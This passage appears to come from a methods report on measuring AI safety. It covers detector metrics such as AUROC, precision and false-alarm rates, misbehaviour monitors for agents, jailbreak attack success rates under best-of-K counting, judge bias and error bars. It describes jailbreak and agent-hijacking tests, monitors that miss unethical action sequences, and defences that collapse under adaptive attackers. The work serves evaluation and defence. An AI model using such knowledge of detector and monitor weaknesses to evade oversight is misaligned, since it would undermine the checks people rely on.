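When harmful cases are rare, a detector can score high accuracy by never raising an alarm, as the example with 100 batches showed. With one harmful case in 1,000, the detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is 95.0% accurate, and switching it off would raise that to 99.9%. One team in the oesophagus contest reported 97.25% accuracy on its own validation images, although its system missed about a third of the positives. Only about 5% of those images were positive, so a system that never raised an alarm would have scored about 95%.

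AUROC has a different weakness. It is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. This area equals the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Each rate is calculated within one class, so AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless cases.

AUROC averages a detector's true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Half of that range is above 50%, which no operator would accept. False-positive rates up to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught no harmful cases at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

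Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. One ranked many positives at the very top, and the other ranked few positives at the bottom. The score distributions they used imply that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first classifier would find 32% of positives and the second would find 4%.

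AUROC also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80, and the tester adds three harmless cases for every one already there, all easy enough to score below every harmful case. The detector ranks every new pair of harmful and harmless cases correctly, so its AUROC rises to (0.80 + 3 × 1)/4, or 0.95. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the effect of extra negative cases using a real classifier from antibody research. Adding negatives drawn at random did not change the average AUROC, while adding negatives with very low scores raised it. Adding bland prompts to a safety test would raise a detector's AUROC in the same way.

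### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

The choice of harmless prompts also affects a detector's threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues studied this with four chat models, twelve families of jailbreak prompts and four detectors that use a model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt. HiddenDetect uses the model's hidden states, and the fourth detector, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on them.

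The researchers set each threshold twice, once using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and once using about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. They then counted false alarms on 500 other harmless ToxicChat prompts.

A threshold that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts did roughly that on curated prompts, but not on real ones. With curated thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. The range was 12.4–19.8% for the linear probe and 7.8–30.4% for GradSafe. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the curated thresholds overshot 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. (The 20 include a simple baseline that looks only at the text.)

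The researchers calculated that bad luck with a sample of 200 prompts could push the false-alarm rate up to about 9%. Most of the ToxicChat results were higher than that, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The thresholds for MTK and the linear probe were too low because both detectors gave the curated prompts lower scores than real ones. The small sample was not the cause, since MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally few real prompts.

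A low threshold catches more attacks as well, so the curated setting makes detection look better. These are the results for the linear probe, averaged over the twelve families:

| Chat model | Harmless real prompts flagged, curated threshold | Attacks detected, curated threshold | Attacks detected, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
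| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The gap was even wider for MTK on Llama-2. A developer who used only curated prompts could report that MTK detected 96.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of about 5%, but it detected 57.0% when the threshold was set on real traffic.

### High AUROC with low detection

A 5% false-positive rate is already generous for a service whose users are nearly all harmless, so Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a budget of 1%. Here are the averages for the four detectors on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

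| Detector | AUROC | Attacks detected, 1% budget | Attacks detected, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

The top three detectors by AUROC rank in the opposite order by detection rate at a 1% false-positive budget. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, at 0.962, while the linear probe had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector at the 1% budget, at 41.6%. A developer who replaced the probe with MTK could report a 0.024 rise in AUROC even though detection at that budget fell by more than half. The probe's measured false-positive rate at that threshold was 0.4%, but if only one case in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would still be only about 9%.

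Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and, for most of the models, GradSafe. The mismatch between AUROC and detection doesn't depend on those adaptations, since it also appears when MTK is compared with the probe.

The mismatch can be extreme within a single attack family. For one family of suffix attacks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% false-positive budget. On Llama-2, it detected 11.4% of the same family at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% when that rate rose to 7.6%. The attack prompts' scores were clustered just below the threshold. When scores are clustered this way, a slightly different sample of harmless prompts could move the threshold enough to make a failed detector look like a major advance.

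In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget.

### Fifty seeds and a changed reference bank

MTK's developers released it with one fixed seed for each chat model. The seed determines which prompts go into the reference bank, which attack prompts the test uses, and the outcome of a random part of the scoring method. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the released evaluation with seeds 0 to 49, adding the released seed where it fell outside that range. The released seed ranked second by average AUROC for Llama-2 and first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

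They do not infer why the developers chose those seeds. A user who runs MTK with a new seed should expect a somewhat lower AUROC than the released one, and the size of the drop depends on how much the runs vary. Average AUROC varied relatively little here, but detection of single families varied widely. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family ranged from 0 to 100% across seeds, with a median of 30.3%. The released seed gave 100%.

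Because the seed changes several things at once, the researchers also held the attack prompts and scoring method fixed and redrew only the reference bank. Detection of that family still ranged from 0 to 100%. They interpret this result cautiously because the variation between banks was not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

A controlled experiment gave clearer evidence that the bank of reference prompts matters. The researchers replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix family, none of them taken from the test. On Llama-3, this raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts left detection of the suffix family at 0.2%. On Mistral, adding the suffix-like prompts lowered detection from 43.8%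 to 32.4% for the suffix family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the rest. A developer who reported only the suffix family on Llama-3 would show a large gain and omit the decline in the other families.

All four chat models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. The attackers used published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors, so the detection rates are probably too high. The rates also count attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They recommend reporting the false-positive rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each family at a stated budget, with AUROC as a supplement. For detectors that use a bank of reference prompts, they also recommend reporting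 results from several draws of the bank.

### Monitors for rare misbehaviour

The same arithmetic applies to monitors for AI agents. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 sequences of actions, grouped in pairs that share a task. Only one sequence in each pair leads to an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the sequence ends.

On a balanced set like this, a monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, ahead of GPT-4o's average of 0.613. F1 on a balanced set thus favors monitors that flag everything, much as accuracy favors monitors that flag nothing when harmful cases are rare. If 8% of the sequences were unethical, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.15.

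*PreAct-Bench* therefore also reports precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in collections of real chatbot traffic. At that rate, a detector that is right about 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones has a precision of 44%. Here are three of the monitors:

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced set | Unethical sequences missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
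| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |

Gemma has the highest F1 of the three, but about two thirds of its flags would be false. None of the monitors met the benchmark's standard for being informative, which required missing at most 25% of unethical sequences with a precision of at least 70%.

The paper acknowledges that the 8% figure is a stand-in, because it describes what users ask for, not how often models misbehave. If misbehaviour is rarer, precision will be lower. At one case of misbehaviour in 1,000, Gemma's error rates imply a precision of about 0.6%. GPT-5.4's perfect score may also overstate its precision, because a monitor that raised no false alarms on, say, 500 harmless sequences could still have a true false-positive rate of 0.6%. With that rate and GPT-5.4's recall, precision would be about 10% at one case in 1,000.

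When misbehaviour is rare, developers also have few examples to train on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on a model's internal activations using 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had hundreds or thousands of negatives. The two tasks were recognising spam emails and recognising dishonest answers.

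For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty, so spam had the smaller gain in AUROC but the larger gain in recall. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

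The test sets were half positive and half negative. That doesn't bias AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but precision on such a set would be of little use to an operator whose model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations. The results support training with many negatives when positives are scarce, but they don't show that the resulting alarms would be reliable in use. Spam is also a much easier concept than deliberate deception.

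### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

Many researchers have concluded that AUROC is the wrong measure when positives are rare, and that testers should use the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall as the detector's threshold changes, and the area under it, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for the precision-recall curve because it makes false alarms visible. At one threshold, one of their simulated classifiers found 500 of 1,000 positives and flagged 16% of the negatives. Increasing the number of negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 left the ROC curve unchanged, but it raised the number of false alarms from 160 to 1,600 and cut the share of flags that were correct from about three quarters to about a quarter.

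They also retested five programs that search for genes for microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate other genes). One test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another program had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106, so which of the two looked better depended on the measure.

Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the coordinates of a point on the curve. They consider AUPRC the unstable metric. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.001 when one case in 1,000 is positive. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill and found that AUPRC changed drastically with the share of positives, while AUROC stayed the same. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC,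 dividing AUPRC by the base rate or rescaling the result did not remove the effect. A rise in AUPRC from one test set to another may therefore reflect only a larger share of positives.

For people who care mainly about the highest-scoring cases, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a stated limit such as 10%. The partial AUROC distinguished two simulated classifiers, modelled on Saito and Rehmsmeier's, that the full AUROC did not, and it didn't change with the base rate.

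McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen positive case. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR] and AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR / flag rate],

where E means the average over positive cases and the flag rate is the share of all cases above the threshold. Strict thresholds flag few cases, so dividing by the flag rate gives false alarms near the top of the ranking extra weight in AUPRC. AUROC gives them all the same weight.

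Suppose a detector ranks six cases, from highest score to lowest, as harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless. Its AUROC is 5/8, or 0.625, and its average precision, a common way to calculate AUPRC, is 0.50. Swapping the first two cases corrects one mistake and raises both measures to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth cases instead raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises average precision only to 0.58.

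The value of correcting a mistake depends on how the detector is used. If reviewers can read only the few highest-scoring cases, mistakes among those cases matter most. If missing a harmful case would be a disaster, the operator will set a low threshold, and mistakes among lower-scoring cases matter more. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on the relative harm of false alarms and misses, and that the rarity of positives is not itself a reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where a miss does serious harm. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

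The fairness condition comes from another of their theorems. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will tend to be in the group where they are more common. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and under one procedure it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar.

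McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced. They found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, go further in defending AUROC, and see no grounds for calling it misleading, since it measures only how well the scores separate the two classes. They object to AUPRC because it leaves out true negatives, and to the partial AUROC because a fixed limit on one error rate ignores the base rate and the other error rate. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, only F1 met neither of their two main criteria. But they also say that no AUROC value can establish that a model is useful. They recommend reporting AUROC with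 a calibration plot (which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies), the distribution of scores in each class, and a measure of practical value such as net benefit.

Net benefit subtracts false alarms from catches, after weighting the false alarms at a rate the user chooses. The detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate caught 80 harmful cases and raised 4,995 false alarms in 100,000 cases. If an operator would accept nine false alarms for one catch, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a catch. The net benefit is then 80 − 4,995/9, or −475 catches, so the operator would be better off with no detector. If the operator would accept 99 false alarms for one catch, the net benefit is 80 − 4,995/99, or about +30 catches.

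Both camps accept that an operator can't work out from AUROC alone how many alarms will be false, but they disagree about what to report beside it. Tehabsim and colleagues want the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. Van Calster and colleagues' objection to fixed limits would apply to this one too, and it has some force. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, even a detector that catches every attack would have a precision of only 9% at that false-positive rate. A fixed limit is still useful for comparing safety detectors, because developers can agree on it before anyone knows the base rate. If they also publish the false-positive rate they measured on realistic traffic, each operator can work out precision and net benefit for their own service.

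## Attack success rates recomputed under one counting rule

Detector tests usually score each prompt once, but jailbreak testers may try the same request many times and then have to combine the results into one attack success rate (ASR). Under a best-of-K rule, such as the any-of-five rule, a request counts as a success if at least one of K tries works. The one-shot rate allows only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues examined published comparisons that had mixed these rules, then ran experiments to measure how much the number of tries affected the ASR.

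### From one try to 392

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, because all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes 10% over 10 tries, 63% over 100 and 98% over 392.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, the jailbreak Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 with 392 answers per request, while the jailbreak GCG scored 0.31 with one. A separate scoring program picked the most promising of the 392 answers, and the judge evaluated only that answer. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, having the judge also pick the answer made only a modest difference, so 0.89 is close to a true best-of-392 rate.

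If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 0.56% per try would be enough to reach an attack success rate of 0.89 over 392 tries. GCG had produced 500 candidate prompts for each request on the way to its final one, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring the best of 392 of those as a fairer test.

### The rerun

The Generation Exploitation paper had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. These settings control how the model picks its next word. For example, raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 requests and 49 settings but collected 49 answers to each request at every setting. This let them compare one try with 49 tries at the same setting. They also added two temperatures above the original range.

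On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more varied. Most of the settings' apparent effect therefore came from combining varied answers with many tries. The settings seem to matter more for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, whose one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

The results for individual requests explain how the success rate over 49 tries could rise while the average rate per try stayed flat. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. The rate over 49 tries still rose because a small chance on each try adds up to a large chance of at least one success.

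### Why the spread across requests matters

A one-shot rate of 20% is compatible with almost any best-of-50 rate from 20% to 100%. Here are three invented sets of requests:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for a fifth of requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 96% for a fifth of requests, 1% for the rest | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| 20% for every request | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

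The change from the first row to the second resembles what happened in the rerun. The easy requests became slightly harder and the impossible ones became barely possible, so the one-shot rate stayed at 20% but the best-of-50 rate rose to 52%.

Putting an average one-shot rate into the formula therefore doesn't give the correct best-of-K rate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an AI agent's resistance to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in data divert the agent from its task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate over five harmful tasks of 57% at one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%. The attack must therefore have had little or no chance in some of the test scenarios.

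Using each request's own observed rate causes the opposite error, underestimating success over more tries. Suppose a request succeeds once in 500 tries on average. A tester who makes 100 tries has an 82% chance of seeing no success and would then put the rate at zero, but the request's actual chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries is 86%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on 159 requests from HarmBench. For the Text Augmentation attack on GPT-4.1-mini, rates observed over 100 tries predicted a success rate of 77.2% over 1,000 tries, but the measured rate was 92.6%.

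The paper's method estimates how the chance of success varies across requests, including chances too small to show up in 100 tries. It assumes these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The method predicted a success rate of 89.4%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, it cut the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7.

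How fast the average rises at large K depends mostly on the hardest requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a puzzle in earlier jailbreak data. For any single request, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over requests had followed a much slower curve:

−log(ASR over K tries) ≈ aK^(−b),

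where a and b are constants for a given model and kind of attack. They proved that this curve, a power law, appears when enough requests have success rates very close to zero. Each one gives way quickly on its own scale, but there are always some that haven't yet. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, and its average rose faster than a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law at all, which is a reason to trust measured rates over extrapolated ones.

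The spread can also change which attack looks stronger. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Text Augmentation succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a rival method, on a single try, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. Over 1,000 tries, it led by 92.6% to 75.2%. A paper that gave both methods the same number of tries could still make either look better by choosing that number.

### Resampling as a baseline

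A new attack should at least beat repeatedly asking the unaltered request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per request but the baseline, the unaltered request, only one try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the strongest method scored 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each unaltered request 50 tries at a high temperature, the baseline scored 0.83. Many of the other methods had scored below 0.6.

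The two teams used different judges, so the true remaining gap could be larger or smaller than 0.05. The result still removes most of the evidence that sophisticated attacks add much on this model, because the original comparison with 0.31 mixed the effect of the attack with the effect of 50 tries.

Both scores are questionable because some of the 160 "harmful" requests are acceptable to answer, and answering those isn't a safety failure, however many tries it takes. Some requests ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

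### Two meanings of "top-1"

Even when a paper names its counting rule, the rule can be unclear because other papers use the same name differently. Chu and colleagues use "top-1" for a best-of-K rule in which each request may succeed with a different attack prompt. The GPTFuzzer paper uses "top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt template, applied to every request.

The success rate of the best single template can be much lower than the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds. Suppose an attacker tries three templates on ten requests. The first works on requests 1 to 4, the second on 4 to 7 and the third on 7 to 10. The best single template succeeds on 40% of the requests, while at least one template succeeds on 100% of them.

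Choosing the best template adds a further bias if the researchers use the same requests to choose it and to score it. If 20 templates each have a 10% chance of succeeding on any of 50 requests, the highest-scoring one will average about 18.5% on those requests but only 10% on new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the score on the original requests and the score on new ones as different estimands, and they note that both are usually called ASR.

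### Defences at one attempt and at 100

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests a fix. Suppose every request has a 20% chance of a harmful answer per try. Fix A lowers that chance to 2% for every request. Fix B lowers it to zero for 80% of requests and leaves it at 20% for the rest.

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| Fix A | 2% | 18% | 87% |
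| Fix B | 4% | 18% | 20% |

At one try, fix A looks twice as good as fix B, and its developer could report a 90% reduction in harmful answers. Over 100 tries, fix A reduces the attack success rate by only 13%, while fix B reduces it by 80%. The one-try result is still relevant to ordinary users, who rarely ask for the same harmful thing 100 times, but it is little help in predicting how often a determined attacker would succeed.

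Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a real defence weakening over repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, and an attacker who learns from failures breaks that assumption. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, while with a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A test that stopped after 200 rounds would have missed the collapse, and no calculation from the early rounds would have predicted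 it. For this kind of attacker, a best-of-K rate has to come from a test that runs K rounds.

### Judges that err unequally

An equal number of tries doesn't make a comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on each side. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two systems with the same true rate of harmful answers (α = 0.5), the judge's 80% accuracy and the two expected scores are enough to work out its true- and false-positive rates:

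| | TPR | FPR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The judge mislabels harmful answers as harmless more often for system A, and harmless answers as harmful more often for system B. A developer who replaced B with A could report a drop of 14 percentage points in harmful answers without making anything safer. Testing more requests would make the false result look more certain without correcting it.

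Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo the bias by taking the formula for the expected score, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), and solving it for α:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction gives 0.5 for both systems, but the judge's error rates must be measured separately for each system. With the average rates, 0.83 and 0.23, the correction gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers rarely report a judge's accuracy for each target model.

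They also give evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In one attack paper, the judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. A rule-based judge in the same paper gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

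Best-of-K scoring makes false positives more damaging, because one mistaken verdict is enough to count a request as a success. Suppose a model refuses a request every time and the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successes. If the errors are independent, the request has a 39% chance of being counted as a success over 50 tries. An attack with a larger K can therefore score higher than other attacks through the judge's mistakes alone.

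*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from five attack methods and four open-weight models. An automatic judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). One of the methods, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision.

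That correction can't add back harmful answers that the judge missed, because people labelled only the answers that the judge had flagged. It can also overcorrect when a request has several flagged answers. If each has a 22% chance of being truly harmful and the errors are independent, five of them give a 71% chance that at least one is. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting a success. They also found that four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of the labelled answers. This result probably understates how well judges do overall, because the subset left out every answer that the initial judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals.

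### When best-of-K is the right measure

Feng and colleagues regard a high best-of-K rate as a realistic measure of risk. They argue that one-shot tests systematically understate the danger because attackers can automate thousands of tries and need only one success. CAISI also advises testing with multiple attempts when an attacker could easily repeat an attack. This argument is sound for a persistent attacker, and it doesn't conflict with the criticism of the 0.89 and 0.31 figures. Chouldechova and colleagues accept best-of-K rates as long as both sides of a comparison use the same rule and a new attack beats plain resampling.

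A reader therefore needs to know K and what the percentage counts. Anthropic reports that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its improved browser safeguards, when the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The share of environments that the attacker broke into at least once could be almost as low as 1.4%, or as high as 76% if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

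Matching K can take an extra step when a benchmark has more attacks of one kind than another. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counts how many of 90 test cases have at least one successful attack, but each case has fewer attacks of the type the paper focuses on than of the other types. The paper therefore adds a second count that uses the same number of attacks per case for both groups, drawn at random.

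Another approach is to report the average number of tries per successful attack. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average number of tries per request by the success rate, then compares the result with and without a defence. If attackers average 5 tries per request and succeed on half of the requests without the defence, they need 10 tries per success. If they average 40 tries and succeed on a fifth of the requests with the defence, they need 200 tries per success, or 20 times as many.

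The number of tries per success still depends on when the attacker gives up. Suppose a fifth of requests succeed on the first try and the rest never do. With a limit of 10 tries, the attacker makes an average of 8.2 tries per request, or 41 per success. With a limit of 100, the attacker makes 401 tries per success, although the model is just as safe. Two defences are comparable on this measure only if the testers used the same limit.

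Testers can avoid committing to one K by publishing the number of tries and successes for each request. If c of n independent tries succeeded, the chance that K tries drawn from those n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Feng and colleagues cite this formula from research on code generation. A request with 5 successes in 100 tries gets 5% for one try and 42% for ten. Averaging over requests gives the attack success rate for any K up to n, so readers can put two attacks on the same footing even if their developers reported different rules.

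## Statistical theory: how wide the error bars should be

Two tests with the same judge and number of tries can still give different rates by chance. An error bar estimates how large these differences are likely to be. Each of the usual formulas accounts for only some sources of random variation, so testers can calculate an error bar correctly and still get one that is too narrow for their claim.

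### Four sources of variation

The rate of harmful answers depends on which requests are in the test, which answers the model happened to give, which training run produced the model and which judge scored the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of items data noise and the variation from sampling answers prediction noise. The two add up. For n items with K answers each,

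SE² = (V_items + V_answers / K) / n,

where SE is the standard error, V_items is the variance between items in their chance of a harmful answer, and V_answers is the average variance among answers to the same item.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time and is tested on 200 requests. If it always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest, all the variance lies between requests, and the standard error is 1.5 percentage points however many answers the testers collect for each request. If every request instead has a 5% chance of a harmful answer, all the variance lies between answers, and collecting five answers per request cuts the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.7.

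Some testers run the test several times and use the spread between runs as the error bar. For the model that always fails on the same requests, that error bar would be zero, although a fresh set of 200 requests could easily give a failure rate of 3% or 7%. Wang criticises the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for using this error bar.

| Error bar | Choice of items | Sampled answers | Training run | Choice of judge |
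|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between repeated runs on the same items | No | Yes | No | No |
| Standard error over items | Yes, if items are independent | Yes | No | No |
| Clustered standard error | Yes, including items with a shared source | Yes | No | No |
| Spread between retrained models on the same items | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interval corrected for the judge's measured error rates | Yes | Yes | No | Only errors that the labelled sample reveals |

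Error bars should account for variation between training runs when a researcher claims that a new training method makes models safer, because the method might produce a worse model next time. This isn't necessary for a developer who claims only that one finished model is safer than another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) divides the variance in jailbreak results among the data recipe, the base model and the seed used in later training, and calculates a standard error for studies that train only one model.

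### When failures are few

The standard error of a rate s measured on n independent items is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a rate of 5% on 100 items, this is 2.2 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

The formula fails when none of the sampled answers is harmful. With s = 0 the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never gives a harmful answer. A model with a true rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of giving no harmful answers to 100 requests. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.95% for the true rate. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

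*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of a clean result.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the usual interval for any test with fewer than a few hundred items. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve, and the 1.96 in the usual interval comes from that curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so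 less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test results, were also too narrow.

They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval uses a different approximation that doesn't collapse at 0% or 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then updates it with the data. After S harmful answers in N, the updated belief is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson or exact interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. For two possible results on 100 items, the 95% intervals are:

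| Method | 0 harmful answers | 5 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (normal approximation) | 0–0% | 0.7–9.3% |
| Wilson | 0–3.7% | 2.2–11.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform starting assumption | 0.03–3.6% | 2.2–11.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–3.6% | 1.6–11.3% |

The upper limits for 0 in 100 are above 3% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

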